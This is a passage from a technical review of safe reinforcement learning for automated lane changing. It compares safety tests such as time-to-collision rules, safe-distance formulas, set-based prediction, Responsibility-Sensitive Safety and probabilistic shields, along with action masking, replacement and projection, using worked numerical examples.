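Before the student began to learn, the teacher alone already crashed in only 1 percent of drives in medium traffic, and the trained student crashed at the same rate. The student drove faster than the teacher, at 21.80 m/s compared with 18.82 m/s, and had a lower safety cost, at 0.11 compared with 0.25.

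With fixed intervention and none of the three adaptive components, the student crashed in 34 to 39 percent of drives. It may have relied on the teacher to handle danger and never learned to do so itself. EGPO also uses intervention and did much better, so intervention alone does not explain the failure. Removing only the adaptive threshold raised the crash rate to between 6 and 9 percent, a larger increase than from removing either of the other two components.

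Huang and colleagues also derive a bound on the difference in return between the teacher and the mixture of teacher and student:

$$\left|J(\pi^{\text{mix}})-J(\pi^T)\right|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-\omega)\,R_{\max}\sqrt{-\log\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The coefficient $\omega$ measures the teacher's effective share of control, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and $\delta$ is the student's minimum probability for any action. With five actions, $\delta$ cannot exceed 0.2. At $\gamma=0.99$, the right-hand side of the bound is then at least $17{,}900\,(1-\omega)R_{\max}$, but no two returns can differ by more than $100R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $\omega$ exceeds about 0.994, when the teacher makes nearly all the decisions that matter. The bound applies to return, and the researchers state that it does not guarantee safety.

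### Advice when the learner is uncertain

Abouelazm and colleagues let the learner request advice before a dangerous event. Their network has several output heads trained on different parts of the replay memory. Disagreement among the heads indicates an unfamiliar situation, and a wide spread among the worse predicted returns indicates a risky action. The learner requests advice when either measure exceeds a chosen percentile of its recent values. This threshold adapts to the scale of the estimates, but it also keeps triggering requests after uncertainty has levelled off. At the 90th percentile, about one step in ten would still exceed each threshold.

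When the learner requests advice, the expert controls the vehicle for several steps, and the learner must then wait before asking again. A budget limits the total advice. The tests took place in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights, where the learner controlled only acceleration. The expert was CARLA's rule-based traffic controller, which has access to the exact state of every vehicle.

| Training | Success in dense traffic | Success in the densest traffic |
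|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67% | 55% |
| One step of advice, 50% budget | 67% | 53% |
| Five steps of advice, 50% budget | 74% | 61% |
| Five steps of advice, 75% budget | 64% | 47% |

Single-step advice did not help, probably because it never showed the learner a complete manoeuvre. A budget of 75 percent was worse than no advice, which the researchers attribute to the learner relying too much on the expert. Ending advice early, once the learner's own action looked better, raised success with the larger budget to 72 and 59 percent.

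The gains of six to seven percentage points are only slightly larger than the variation between runs, and each version had only three training seeds. The best version in the table still failed in 26 percent of drives in dense traffic and 39 percent in the densest traffic, where failure means colliding, leaving the road or running out of time. Adding a rule that stopped the vehicle whenever the risk estimate was unusually high raised success in dense traffic only to 76 percent.

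## How a lane change is tested for safety

A safety test is a calculation that labels an action safe or unsafe. A teacher can intervene against a dangerous action only if its software has such a test. Every safety filter, the module that blocks or changes unsafe actions, also needs one.

The test normally runs while the vehicle drives. Krasowski (2024) explains in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that verifying a policy in advance would require checking it in every possible traffic situation and repeating the check after every training update. An online test covers only the actions available in the current situation.

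Six kinds of test are common:

| Test | Input | Output | Guarantee | Computing cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap or time-to-collision rule | Gaps and closing speeds | Pass or fail | None | Negligible | Ignores stopping distances |
| Safe-distance formula | Speeds, braking rates, reaction time | Minimum gap | No rear-end collision if the assumed values hold | Negligible | Real driver brakes later or less hard |
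| Set-based prediction | Positions, speeds, road map, physical and legal limits | Area that other vehicles could occupy | No collision if all vehicles stay within the limits | High | Leaves too little free space in dense traffic |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Positions and speeds along and across the road, agreed limits | Whether a situation is dangerous, and the required response | Ego vehicle causes no collision if the limits hold | Low | Limits do not fit the road or driver |
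| Probabilistic shield | Finite model of traffic with probabilities | Actions with acceptable risk | Limited risk over a fixed horizon if the model is accurate | High to compute, low to use | Inaccurate model or short horizon |
| Learned predictor | Recent states and actions | Predicted states or risk | None | Low after training | Situations missing from the training data |

### Gaps and time to collision

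The simplest rules set a minimum time to collision. In *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, a lane change must leave a time to collision of at least 2.5 seconds with vehicles in the target lane. Researchers commonly treat about 1.5 seconds as critical for rear-end conflicts. The paper's learned policies had no collisions in 100 test episodes, but they were also protected by conventional controllers that kept safe headways and a central program that stopped two vehicles from merging into the same gap.

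Like a penalty based on time to collision, this rule alone would permit tailgating at equal speeds. Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding a minimum gap $d_{\min}$:

$$d-T_{\min}\,\Delta v>d_{\min}$$

Here $d$ is the gap, $\Delta v$ the closing speed and $T_{\min}$ the minimum time to collision. For a lane change, the inequality must hold for the vehicle ahead in the current lane and for the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane. The program keeps checking during the manoeuvre and steers back if the inequality fails. It does not check the vehicle behind in the original lane, which may have moved closer, so steering back can be dangerous too.

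The truck filter in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) accounts for the time the truck spends in both lanes. It checks the gap to the vehicle ahead in the old lane while the truck leaves that lane, and the gap to the vehicle ahead in the new lane from entry until the end of the manoeuvre. It checks the gap to the vehicle behind in the new lane only on entry, so it relies on that driver to slow down afterwards if necessary.

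Rules based on closing speed alone also don't account for how far vehicles travel while braking. A 2.5-second rule requires a gap of 12.5 metres whether the two vehicles drive at 10 and 5 m/s or at 36 and 31 m/s. If the vehicle ahead brakes fully at 8 m/s² and the one behind does the same a second later, the slower pair needs about 15 metres and the faster pair about 57.

### The safe-distance formula

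Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, calculate the safe distance as

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a_{\max}}+v_f\,t_{\text{react}}$$

where $v_f$ is the follower's speed, $v_l$ the leader's speed, $a_{\max}$ the braking rate of both vehicles and $t_{\text{react}}$ the follower's reaction time. A vehicle that brakes at $a_{\max}$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2a_{\max})$ before it stops. The first term is therefore the difference between the two stopping distances, and the second is the distance that the follower covers before it starts to brake. In a lane change, the ego vehicle is the follower of one neighbour and the leader of another, so the formula applies twice.

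Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and wants to move in front of a car that is 50 metres behind in the target lane and travelling at 36 m/s (130 km/h). Krasowski and colleagues assume a braking rate of 11.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.32 seconds, which gives

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{36^2-25^2}{2\times 11.5}+36\times 0.32\approx 41\text{ m}$$

The next table compares this result with results under other assumptions. The third row uses the inequality of Nageshrao and colleagues with illustrative values of 3 seconds and 15 metres.

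| Test | Required gap | Result at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision of at least 2.5 s | 28 m | Pass |
| Safe distance with 11.5 m/s² and 0.32 s | 41 m | Pass |
| 3 s × closing speed + 15 m | 48 m | Pass |
| Safe distance with 8 m/s² and 1 s | 78 m | Fail |

Whether a lane change passes the safety test depends on the assumed braking rate and reaction time. The braking rate of 11.5 m/s² is a common maximum for a mid-size car, but the reaction time of 0.32 seconds is very short for a human driver.

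With a reaction time of one second and braking of 8 m/s², the follower would hit the ego vehicle at a closing speed of 19 m/s if the ego vehicle braked equally hard as soon as it was in the lane. If the ego vehicle kept its speed instead, the follower could avoid a collision by braking at only 1.6 m/s². The formula requires enough distance for an emergency stop, so it rejects many lane changes that would normally end safely. Human drivers accept more risk, and some in the highway recordings that Krasowski and colleagues used did not keep the safe distance.

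A gap that passes the test can also become too small soon afterwards. At a closing speed of 11 m/s, the 50-metre gap shrinks to below 48 metres after 0.2 seconds and to about 41 metres after 0.8 seconds. A program that repeats the test could start the lane change and abort it almost at once. To prevent this, the test should use the gap expected when the ego vehicle enters the lane.

The values for the vehicle behind are the most uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) points out that the ego vehicle doesn't control the follower and has no information about how hard the follower can brake. The paper therefore calculates a minimum time gap only for vehicles ahead and applies a stricter rule to the follower in the target lane.

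### Set-based prediction

The safe-distance formula covers only a vehicle ahead braking in its lane, while set-based prediction covers every motion of another vehicle that is physically possible and legal. Set-based prediction uses reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system can reach from its present one. For each short interval in the next few seconds, it calculates the whole area that the other vehicle could occupy. An action fails if the ego vehicle's planned path overlaps that area in any interval.

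The area a vehicle could occupy grows quickly with time. A vehicle that can accelerate or brake at 11.5 m/s² may be 5.8 metres ahead of or behind its constant-speed position after one second, and 23 metres after two. If it could accelerate sideways at the same rate, it could cross a whole lane within a second. With such wide limits, hardly any lane change in traffic would pass the safety test.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff use three simplified models to narrow down the area that another vehicle could reach. The first limits the vehicle's acceleration. The second adds the speed limit, engine power, permitted lanes and a ban on reversing. The third excludes positions that the vehicle could reach only by violating its duty to keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle. A law-abiding vehicle will stay within the area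 that all three models permit. If a vehicle breaks one of these rules, the program loosens or drops the corresponding assumption for as long as the violation lasts.

Wang and Althoff compared their set-based prediction with a simpler one in which the vehicles ahead brake as hard as possible but stay in their lanes. In their example, both were adequate for 0.4 seconds. Within one second, however, another car changed lanes, a manoeuvre that only the set-based prediction had included.

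Wang and Althoff's full safety calculation took 473 milliseconds on average, including 185 to predict the other vehicles. They planned a new trajectory every 400 milliseconds, so their prototype would have been too slow for a real vehicle, although they expect a version without Python interfaces to run faster. Krasowski and colleagues' system needed 5.46 seconds per training step, compared with 0.112 without the safety test, mainly because it generated and checked trajectories for every available action instead of only the chosen one.

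The guarantee depends on the assumed limits. Limits that are too wide make the predicted areas fill the road, and the automated vehicle becomes overcautious, as Krasowski and colleagues observed in dense traffic. If the limits are too narrow, a real vehicle can leave its predicted area and cause a collision even though the lane change passed the test. Engineers can look for limits that are too narrow by checking whether recorded vehicles stay within their predicted areas.

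The test also makes assumptions about the ego vehicle's own motion. Krasowski and colleagues allowed two seconds for a lane change and planned 2.7 seconds ahead. Cars on German highways take more than seven seconds on average to change lanes. Testing such a slow lane change would require predicting much further ahead, when the areas other vehicles could occupy are far larger.

### Safe continuations and fail-safe controllers

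An action can be safe for the next second and still make a later collision unavoidable. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and could move into a lane with a stationary queue 60 metres ahead. After one second it would still be 35 metres from the queue, so the lane change would pass a one-second test. But the vehicle needs 39 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so it will hit the queue if other vehicles block the lanes on either side.

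Checking all possible futures is impractical because the number of combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of steps, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) notes. If the ego vehicle has five possible actions and each of four neighbours has three, there are 405 combinations for one step and about $7\times10^{20}$ for eight.

Set-based methods avoid this search by requiring every plan to end in an invariably safe state, one from which the vehicle can avoid collisions indefinitely if others stay within the assumed limits. To check that a safe continuation exists, Krasowski and colleagues add full braking to the end of each planned trajectory and test the result. The vehicle never carries out the added braking. Wang and Althoff require a safe distance to the vehicles ahead and behind at the end of the plan. If the ego vehicle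 is still between two lanes at that point, the distances must be safe in both.

The system also needs a fail-safe controller for when no action passes the test. In the system of Krasowski and colleagues, this is a verified adaptive cruise control that keeps the vehicle in its lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Wang and Althoff's system first continues the last plan that passed. Each plan covers two seconds and a new one is due every 0.4 seconds, so after a failed attempt the vehicle still has 1.6 seconds of verified driving and several chances to find another plan.

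If these attempts also fail, their program switches to an emergency rule. It brakes fully if the gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than the safe distance, and otherwise accelerates fully to avoid a collision with the vehicle behind. Nobody has verified this rule, and no controller could guarantee safety after another vehicle has broken the assumptions.

A guarantee of this kind applies only if the vehicle starts in a safe state. Wang and Althoff's program found no safe plan at the start in 17.6 percent of 2,816 scenarios from recorded highway traffic. In some of these, the recorded drivers may have been too close to each other. In others, the program may have missed a safe plan because it simplifies the set of safe final states, keeping on average only 92 percent of its area.

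Wang and Althoff list 29 earlier studies of reinforcement learning for automated vehicles, and by their classification only four guarantee safety for unlimited time. Others guarantee it for a single time step, for the planning horizon or with a certain probability, and many give no safety guarantee.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No vehicle can rule out every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway may be surrounded by other vehicles, any of which could drive into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) concludes that a vehicle can avoid such situations only by staying parked. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead aims for a vehicle that never causes a collision and that compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

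RSS turns informal rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into distances and required responses. The minimum distance along the road is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

In this formula, $v_r$ is the speed of the rear vehicle and $v_f$ is the speed of the front vehicle. The rear vehicle may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front vehicle brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. When $a_{\text{acc}} = 0$ and both vehicles brake at the same rate, the formula reduces to the earlier safe-distance formula.

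For the lane change in front of the faster car, the minimum safe gap is 118 metres, so the 50-metre gap is far too short. This calculation uses illustrative values: a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 6 m/s² for the rear vehicle and 8 m/s² for the front one. If the ego vehicle could stop instantly, the minimum would be 157 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the response time, acceleration and braking rates, because cautious values cover more real behaviour but also obstruct traffic.

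The formula compares the vehicles' positions only at the start and after both have stopped. This is sufficient if the rear vehicle brakes less sharply than the front one, as RSS assumes. Otherwise the vehicles can collide before they stop. For example, a car braking from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² behind a truck braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² needs only about 6 metres more than the truck to stop, but the gap between them shrinks by 12.5 metres before their speeds are equal.

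RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. It assumes both vehicles accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways, and it adds a small margin. Suppose the ego vehicle moves sideways at 1 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, sideways acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s². The safe distance is then 2.1 metres plus the margin, but two cars 1.8 metres wide are only 1.7 metres apart when centred in adjacent 3.5-metre lanes.

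A situation is dangerous only if the distance along the road and the sideways distance are both too short. At that sideways speed, the ego vehicle therefore needs a safe distance along the road before it starts changing lanes.

The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the follower was already too close along the road when the ego vehicle began to move over, the ego vehicle must stop moving sideways. If the vehicles were already in the same lane and the gap then became too short, the rear vehicle must brake. Drivers must also avoid a collision that someone else is causing, if they can do so without causing another.

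The proof relies on the fact that every collision begins with a dangerous situation, which itself develops from a safe one. The required responses end the dangerous situation without a collision, so no collisions occur if every road user responds properly and stays within the limits. The calculation takes little compute because it treats each neighbour separately and then applies the strictest resulting limit on acceleration.

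### Collisions that the ego vehicle causes

Set-based methods offer a similar guarantee, which Wang and Althoff call "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle is safe as long as other road users obey traffic law. With their test in place, a vehicle that chose random actions never caused a collision, but 11.5 percent of all runs ended in collisions caused by others. Krasowski and colleagues likewise excluded collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause. Many such collisions are artefacts of log replay, in which recorded vehicles follow their original paths and cannot brake for the ego vehicle.

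A study that reports zero collisions may be counting only those attributed to the ego vehicle, and that attribution depends on the assumptions in the test. Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes 50 metres ahead of a faster car, then has to brake hard, and the car hits it. Under an assumed braking rate of 11.5 m/s² and reaction time of 0.32 seconds, the gap was long enough, so the following car is responsible. Under assumed values of 8 m/s² and one second, the gap was too short, so the ego vehicle is responsible. Studies should also report the total number of collisions, because a policy that often leads to other cars hitting the ego vehicle is not safe for its passengers.

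### Probabilistic shields

The previous methods treat an unlikely motion of another vehicle like a likely one, which can make them overcautious. A probabilistic shield uses a model of how likely each outcome is and permits some risk. It is a shield in the original sense, derived from a formal specification and a finite-state model. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, permit an action $a$ in state $s$ if

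$$P_{\max}(s,a)\ge 1-\theta$$

where $P_{\max}(s,a)$ is the probability of staying safe for the next $h$ steps if all later actions are as safe as possible. With the standard threshold $\theta=0.05$, an action with a 96 percent chance of staying safe passes. If no action passes, the shield permits the safest one and any other whose probability is within 0.01 of it.

Usually, nobody knows the probabilities in advance. The method, published in August 2026, estimates them during training and by default recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. It still requires knowledge of which transitions are possible. The estimates are ranges that narrow as data accumulate. If an action's estimated risk is 10 to 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it.

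A shield that is too cautious at first can prevent the program from collecting the data that would prove an action safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the program make 5 percent of its decisions at random, without the shield. This helps learning, but in a car it would reintroduce the random lane changes that a safety filter should prevent.

The method also does not keep track of risks already taken, so a policy can take small risks repeatedly. In a simulated aircraft task with a 5 percent threshold, the final policy was unsafe in about 8 percent of episodes.

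None of the five test environments involved driving, but two show why the program needs to look far enough ahead. In one, it chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1 percent of episodes when the program looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, but always safe when it looked ahead 100 or more.

In the other, the program collected rewards near a gravity well. Extending the horizon from 6 to 100 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47 to 4 percent, but also reduced the mean reward from 24.6 to 8.3.

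These environments had between 202 and 2,000 states. A lane-change model that divided the gap and closing speed of each of four neighbouring vehicles into ten ranges would have 100 million, even without the ego vehicle's own speed and position. Applications to driving have so far concentrated on narrower tasks. For example, *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents a probabilistic shield for automated valet parking near pedestrians and a deterministic one that tolerates delayed observations.

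Isele and colleagues obtained a probabilistic bound without a finite-state model. At intersections, their program predicted that other vehicles would keep their speed and surrounded each prediction with a margin that grew over time, set at three standard deviations in their example. If drivers steer or brake away from danger, the bound on the chance that a vehicle leaves its margin is about 0.9 percent. If they made the same correction towards the ego vehicle, the bound would rise to about 9 percent. The method assumes that other drivers are not hostile, but a mistaken reaction could also weaken its protection.

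### Learned collision predictors

When neither reliable limits nor probabilities are available, a neural network can learn to predict danger from data. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) gave an early example for highway driving in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*. They first trained a policy with the gap rule of Nageshrao and colleagues and recorded its drives. They then trained a recurrent network, which processes sequences, to predict the next several states from past states and actions.

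While training a new policy, the program applied the gap rule to each predicted state. If a state violated the rule, the program imposed a large penalty and added an entry to a separate memory for collisions. Because the predictor did not block actions, it could only discourage dangerous ones. The program still used the simple gap rule to replace actions that were unsafe in the current state.

Over 3,000 evaluation runs, the policy with the predictor had significantly fewer collisions than the one with the gap rule alone. Some collisions still occurred, and their number rose with traffic density. A learned predictor can anticipate typical behaviour that a fixed rule ignores, such as a driver's tendency to close gaps, but it offers no guarantee for rare behaviour, which causes many of the remaining collisions. The risk network in SafeDQN similarly missed some actions that led immediately to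 a crash.

The predictor's training data also become outdated. Baheri and colleagues collected theirs with an earlier policy, and a better policy may drive faster or enter gaps the earlier one avoided. They proposed retraining the predictor about every 100 episodes. Until enough new data arrive, its predictions are least reliable in the situations the policy has just begun to explore.

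## Masking, replacing and projecting unsafe actions

A safety test only labels actions as safe or unsafe, and the program can use those labels in three ways. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement lets the policy choose from all actions and swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. Projection changes an unsafe choice to the nearest safe action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 methods meant to provide hard safety guarantees. Among those applied to driving, seven use replacement, six use masking and five use projection.

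Masking requires checking the safety of every available action, so it takes more computation as the number of actions grows. Replacement requires checking only the chosen action, provided one substitute is already known to be safe. This difference matters when each check is slow, as with set-based prediction.

### How a mask changes the policy

If the policy outputs probabilities, the mask sets those of unsafe actions to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to one:

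$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

Here $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 if the action passes the safety test and 0 if it fails. Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 to a left lane change, 0.3 to keeping the lane and 0.2 to a right lane change. If the left lane change fails the test, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.5. Dividing each by this sum gives 0.6 for keeping the lane and 0.4 for moving right, which preserves their ratio of three to two.

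PPO has to use the masked probabilities throughout, including in the ratio of new to old probability used to limit each update. If the program recorded an unmasked probability of 0.3 for keeping the lane during the drive and then calculated a masked probability of 0.6 during the update, the ratio would be 2 even though the policy had not changed.

If no action passes, the sum is zero, so the formula fails and a fail-safe controller has to take over. If only one action passes, the policy has no choice to learn from. Krasowski and colleagues therefore warn that masking works badly with a test that can verify only one or a few actions.

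A masked DQN picks the safe action with the highest Q-value and explores by choosing randomly among the safe actions. *DRNet* (2023), a lane-change method with five actions, marks each safe action with 1 and each potentially dangerous one with 0 before selecting the highest Q-value. Multiplying the Q-values by these marks would not reliably exclude the dangerous actions. If the only two safe actions had Q-values of −5 and −8, the program would pick a dangerous action because its value would be 0. Programmers usually avoid this by giving masked actions an extremely low value.

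### The maximum in the next state

In DQN, the mask has to apply both when choosing an action and when calculating the learning target, because both steps take a maximum over Q-values.

Suppose the next state has Q-values of 12 for moving left, 8 for keeping the lane and 5 for moving right, and the mask forbids moving left. The vehicle has never moved left in such a state, so the 12 is only an extrapolation by the network. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a target that ignores the mask is $1+0.99\times12\approx12.9$. The correct target uses the best safe action, keeping the lane, and is $1+0.99\times8\approx8.9$.

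An ordinary DQN tends to correct inflated Q-values because they lead the vehicle to try the action, and the estimate falls when the outcome is worse than predicted. The vehicle never takes a masked action, so an inflated Q-value for that action is never corrected this way. The value keeps entering the training targets and inflates the estimates for earlier decisions. The policy then favors situations in which a forbidden lane change has a high estimated value.

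Even an accurate Q-value for an unsafe action can lead to a poor policy. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle et al., 2020) shows this with a path that forks twice. At the first fork, one branch is safe and gives a return of 2. The other leads to a second fork, which offers 3 through an unsafe state or 1 along a safe path. Q-learning without a mask heads for the 3. If the mask applies only to the choice of action, the vehicle still heads for the 3, but the mask blocks the unsafe state at the second fork and the vehicle can get no more than 1.

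Their remedy, constrained Q-learning, restricts the maximum in the update to the set of safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(s')$:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The branch with the unsafe state is now worth only 1, so the policy takes the other branch and gets 2. On a highway, the same mistake could make a car move into the middle lane because the left lane beyond it is fast. If vehicles in the left lane leave no safe gap, the car may get stuck behind a truck when it could have done better by staying in its original lane.

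Kalweit and colleagues extended the example to between one and ten tempting but unsafe branches. They compared constrained Q-learning with Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. Constrained Q-learning needed 25 percent fewer samples with one branch and up to 90 percent fewer with ten, because it never had to learn that the branches were unsafe. They also proved that a related algorithm, constrained policy iteration, converges to the best safe policy, although the proof does not cover neural networks.

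### From Q-masking to constrained Q-learning

Mukadam, Cosgun and colleagues introduced Q-masking for lane changes in 2017. According to Ye and colleagues, it masks the output of a deep Q-network (DQN) so that the learned decisions are consistent with prior knowledge, constraints and information from the low-level controller. In 2018, Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues addressed both unsafe actions and slow learning in *High-level Decision Making for Safe and Reasonable Autonomous Lane Changing*. Their DQN learned faster because it used only 13 continuous inputs.

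*Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018) continues to mask obviously undesirable actions with simple rules when the trained policy is in use. A policy that has learned to avoid a bad action can still select it occasionally because observations vary and the learned network is imperfect.

Kalweit and colleagues classify the methods of Mukadam (2017) and Mirchevska (2018) as applying the mask only when choosing an action. They compared this approach with their own in SUMO. The policy chose whether to move left, move right or keep its lane, while SUMO controlled the speed. The reward depended only on how close the vehicle came to its desired speed.

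The masks allowed only safe lane changes, made the vehicle keep right when there was room, and limited it to two lane changes in 10 seconds. To enforce the limit, the network predicted the number of lane changes over the next five decisions, and the mask removed actions for which the prediction exceeded two. This limits repeated lane switching without a penalty in the reward, but the learned prediction can be wrong.

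All methods learned from the same 500,000 recorded steps, with ten training runs each and tests among 20 to 80 vehicles. Only Constrained DQN obeyed all three rules at every step, and it also drove fast. The DQN with a mask only on action choice did not change lanes in any run. The lane-change limit may have contributed, since the mask would block every lane change if a policy trained purely for speed was predicted to exceed the limit. Two alternatives added penalties to the reward or the training loss. Even after a search over 50 settings each, they either drove fast with many violations or obeyed the rules better but drove slowly.

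Every method in this comparison applied the safety rule when choosing an action, so none made a lane change that the rule classed as unsafe. The experiment therefore shows that masking the target improves driving, but not that it prevents additional collisions.

The researchers also trained a policy on about 20,000 steps from drone recordings of German highways, including about 5,000 lane changes. When tested in the simulator, it did as well as one trained in the simulator in traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles, but the gap between them was larger with 50 or more. The masked target is especially useful with recorded data because the learner cannot try an action to find out that its Q-value is too high.

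### Replacement: the Ford algorithm of 2019

Nageshrao and colleagues, who worked at Ford, combined double DQN with a check that replaces unsafe actions. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. The program creates a Q-network, an older copy of it for the targets, a "safe" buffer and a "collision" buffer.
2. Each episode starts with up to 30 other cars at random positions within 250 metres of the ego vehicle. It lasts for 200 decisions or until a collision, with one decision per second.
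3. The program picks an action by the epsilon-greedy rule.
4. It checks the action. If the action is unsafe, it stores the state, the action and the reward for a collision in the collision buffer, and then replaces the action with a safe one.
5. The vehicle carries out the action, and the program observes the reward and the next state. It stores an actual collision in the collision buffer and any other step in the safe buffer.
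6. The program draws a random sample from both buffers. For a step from the collision buffer, the target is just the collision reward, as if the episode had ended. For a step from the safe buffer, it is the usual double-DQN target.
7. The program adjusts the network towards these targets and updates the older copy at fixed intervals.

The network chooses among 12 actions, which combine three lateral commands with four for speed: accelerate, maintain, brake at 2 m/s² and brake hard at 4 m/s². If a lane change fails the gap rule, the vehicle either cancels the change before it starts or steers back. If the vehicle is too close to a slower car ahead, the replacement action depends on the time to collision. The vehicle brakes hard at 2 seconds or less, brakes normally at up to 3 seconds and otherwise maintains its speed.

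This substitute is plausible, but nobody has proved it safe. With the study's minimum time to collision of 3 seconds and minimum gap of 15 metres, a vehicle closing on the car ahead at 10 m/s first fails the check at 45 metres. Its time to collision is still 4.5 seconds, so it keeps its speed for two more seconds before it brakes. If the car ahead holds its speed, the simulated gap at one-second intervals is 45, 35, 25, 15, 7 and 3 metres. The vehicle narrowly avoids a collision, but it would hit the car ahead if that car braked too.

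With the check, the policy converged after nearly 2,000 of the 10,000 training episodes. Without it, double DQN learned no usable policy and always ended in a collision. A DQN can learn without such a check, however, as Hoel and colleagues' truck policy did, becoming collision-free in its evaluation. The Ford simulation was crowded, and at least 20 percent of decisions were random throughout training, so frequent crashes would have cut most episodes short without the check.

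The trained policy drove faster than a rule-based lane-changing controller in light traffic. In dense traffic, both slowed to the speed of a vehicle that never changed lanes. Separate buffers were only slightly better than prioritized replay.

Nageshrao and colleagues kept the check active after training and counted its interventions over another 30,000 episodes. The number levelled off when the policy stayed fixed, but fell steadily, without reaching zero, when the policy continued to train on the new violations. They suggest that the remaining interventions could come from the network's approximation errors or from the rigidity of the safety rules. If the rules are too rigid, some interventions would be false alarms that further training cannot usefully remove.

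The PPO policy of Ye and colleagues also had a module that replaced actions it labelled "catastrophic" and subtracted a penalty each time. In tests, the policy collided in 0.5 percent of drives and completed 99.15 percent of its mandatory lane changes. Collisions occurred in 7.14 percent of drives under a rule that required a 10-metre gap, and in 6.31 percent under a rule based on time to collision. Requiring a larger gap eliminated collisions but cut the success rate to below 70 percent. The comparison does not include PPO without the module, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from replacing actions.

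### Projection and barrier functions

Replacement may substitute an action that has little to do with what the policy wanted. Projection instead solves an optimisation problem at every step:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\;\lVert a-\hat a\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\varphi(s,\hat a)=1$$

The vehicle carries out $\tilde a$, the safe action closest to the action $a$ selected by the policy. If the policy selects an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the highest safe acceleration is 0.5 m/s², the vehicle accelerates at 0.5 m/s².

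A control barrier function is a common way to calculate the limit. It is a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In a simple version, every action must satisfy

$$\dot h(s,\hat a)\ge-\kappa\,h(s)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The vehicle may approach the edge, but only ever more slowly, and at the edge $h$ may not fall any further.

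Suppose the safe region requires a time headway of at least 1.5 seconds, so that $h=d-1.5v$ for a gap $d$ and a speed $v$. If the vehicle ahead travels at $v_l$, the condition becomes

$$\hat a\le\frac{\kappa\,(d-1.5v)-(v-v_l)}{1.5}$$

For a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s behind one at 22 m/s, with $\kappa=0.5$ per second, the acceleration limit is 0.5 m/s² at a gap of 45 metres. At 39 metres the limit falls to −1.5 m/s², so the vehicle must brake even though its headway is still above 1.5 seconds.

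Designing $h$ is the hard part, especially around moving obstacles. If a car travelling at 5 m/s cut in 37.5 metres ahead, this formula would require braking at 13.3 m/s², more than the vehicle can achieve, so no permitted action would satisfy the condition. A better function would account for stopping distances, but would still need assumptions about where and when other vehicles can cut in.

Another form of projection searches for a multi-step plan that ends in a permanently safe state and whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's choice. If it finds none, the vehicle continues the previous plan. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the safety guarantee when obstacles move, because the set of safe final states then changes with time.

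They also found that small numerical errors could leave the optimisation without a solution. Projection places the vehicle at the edge of the safe region, where few actions may be safe at the next step. They recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a barrier function or a planner of this kind.

### Why continuous steering is harder to mask

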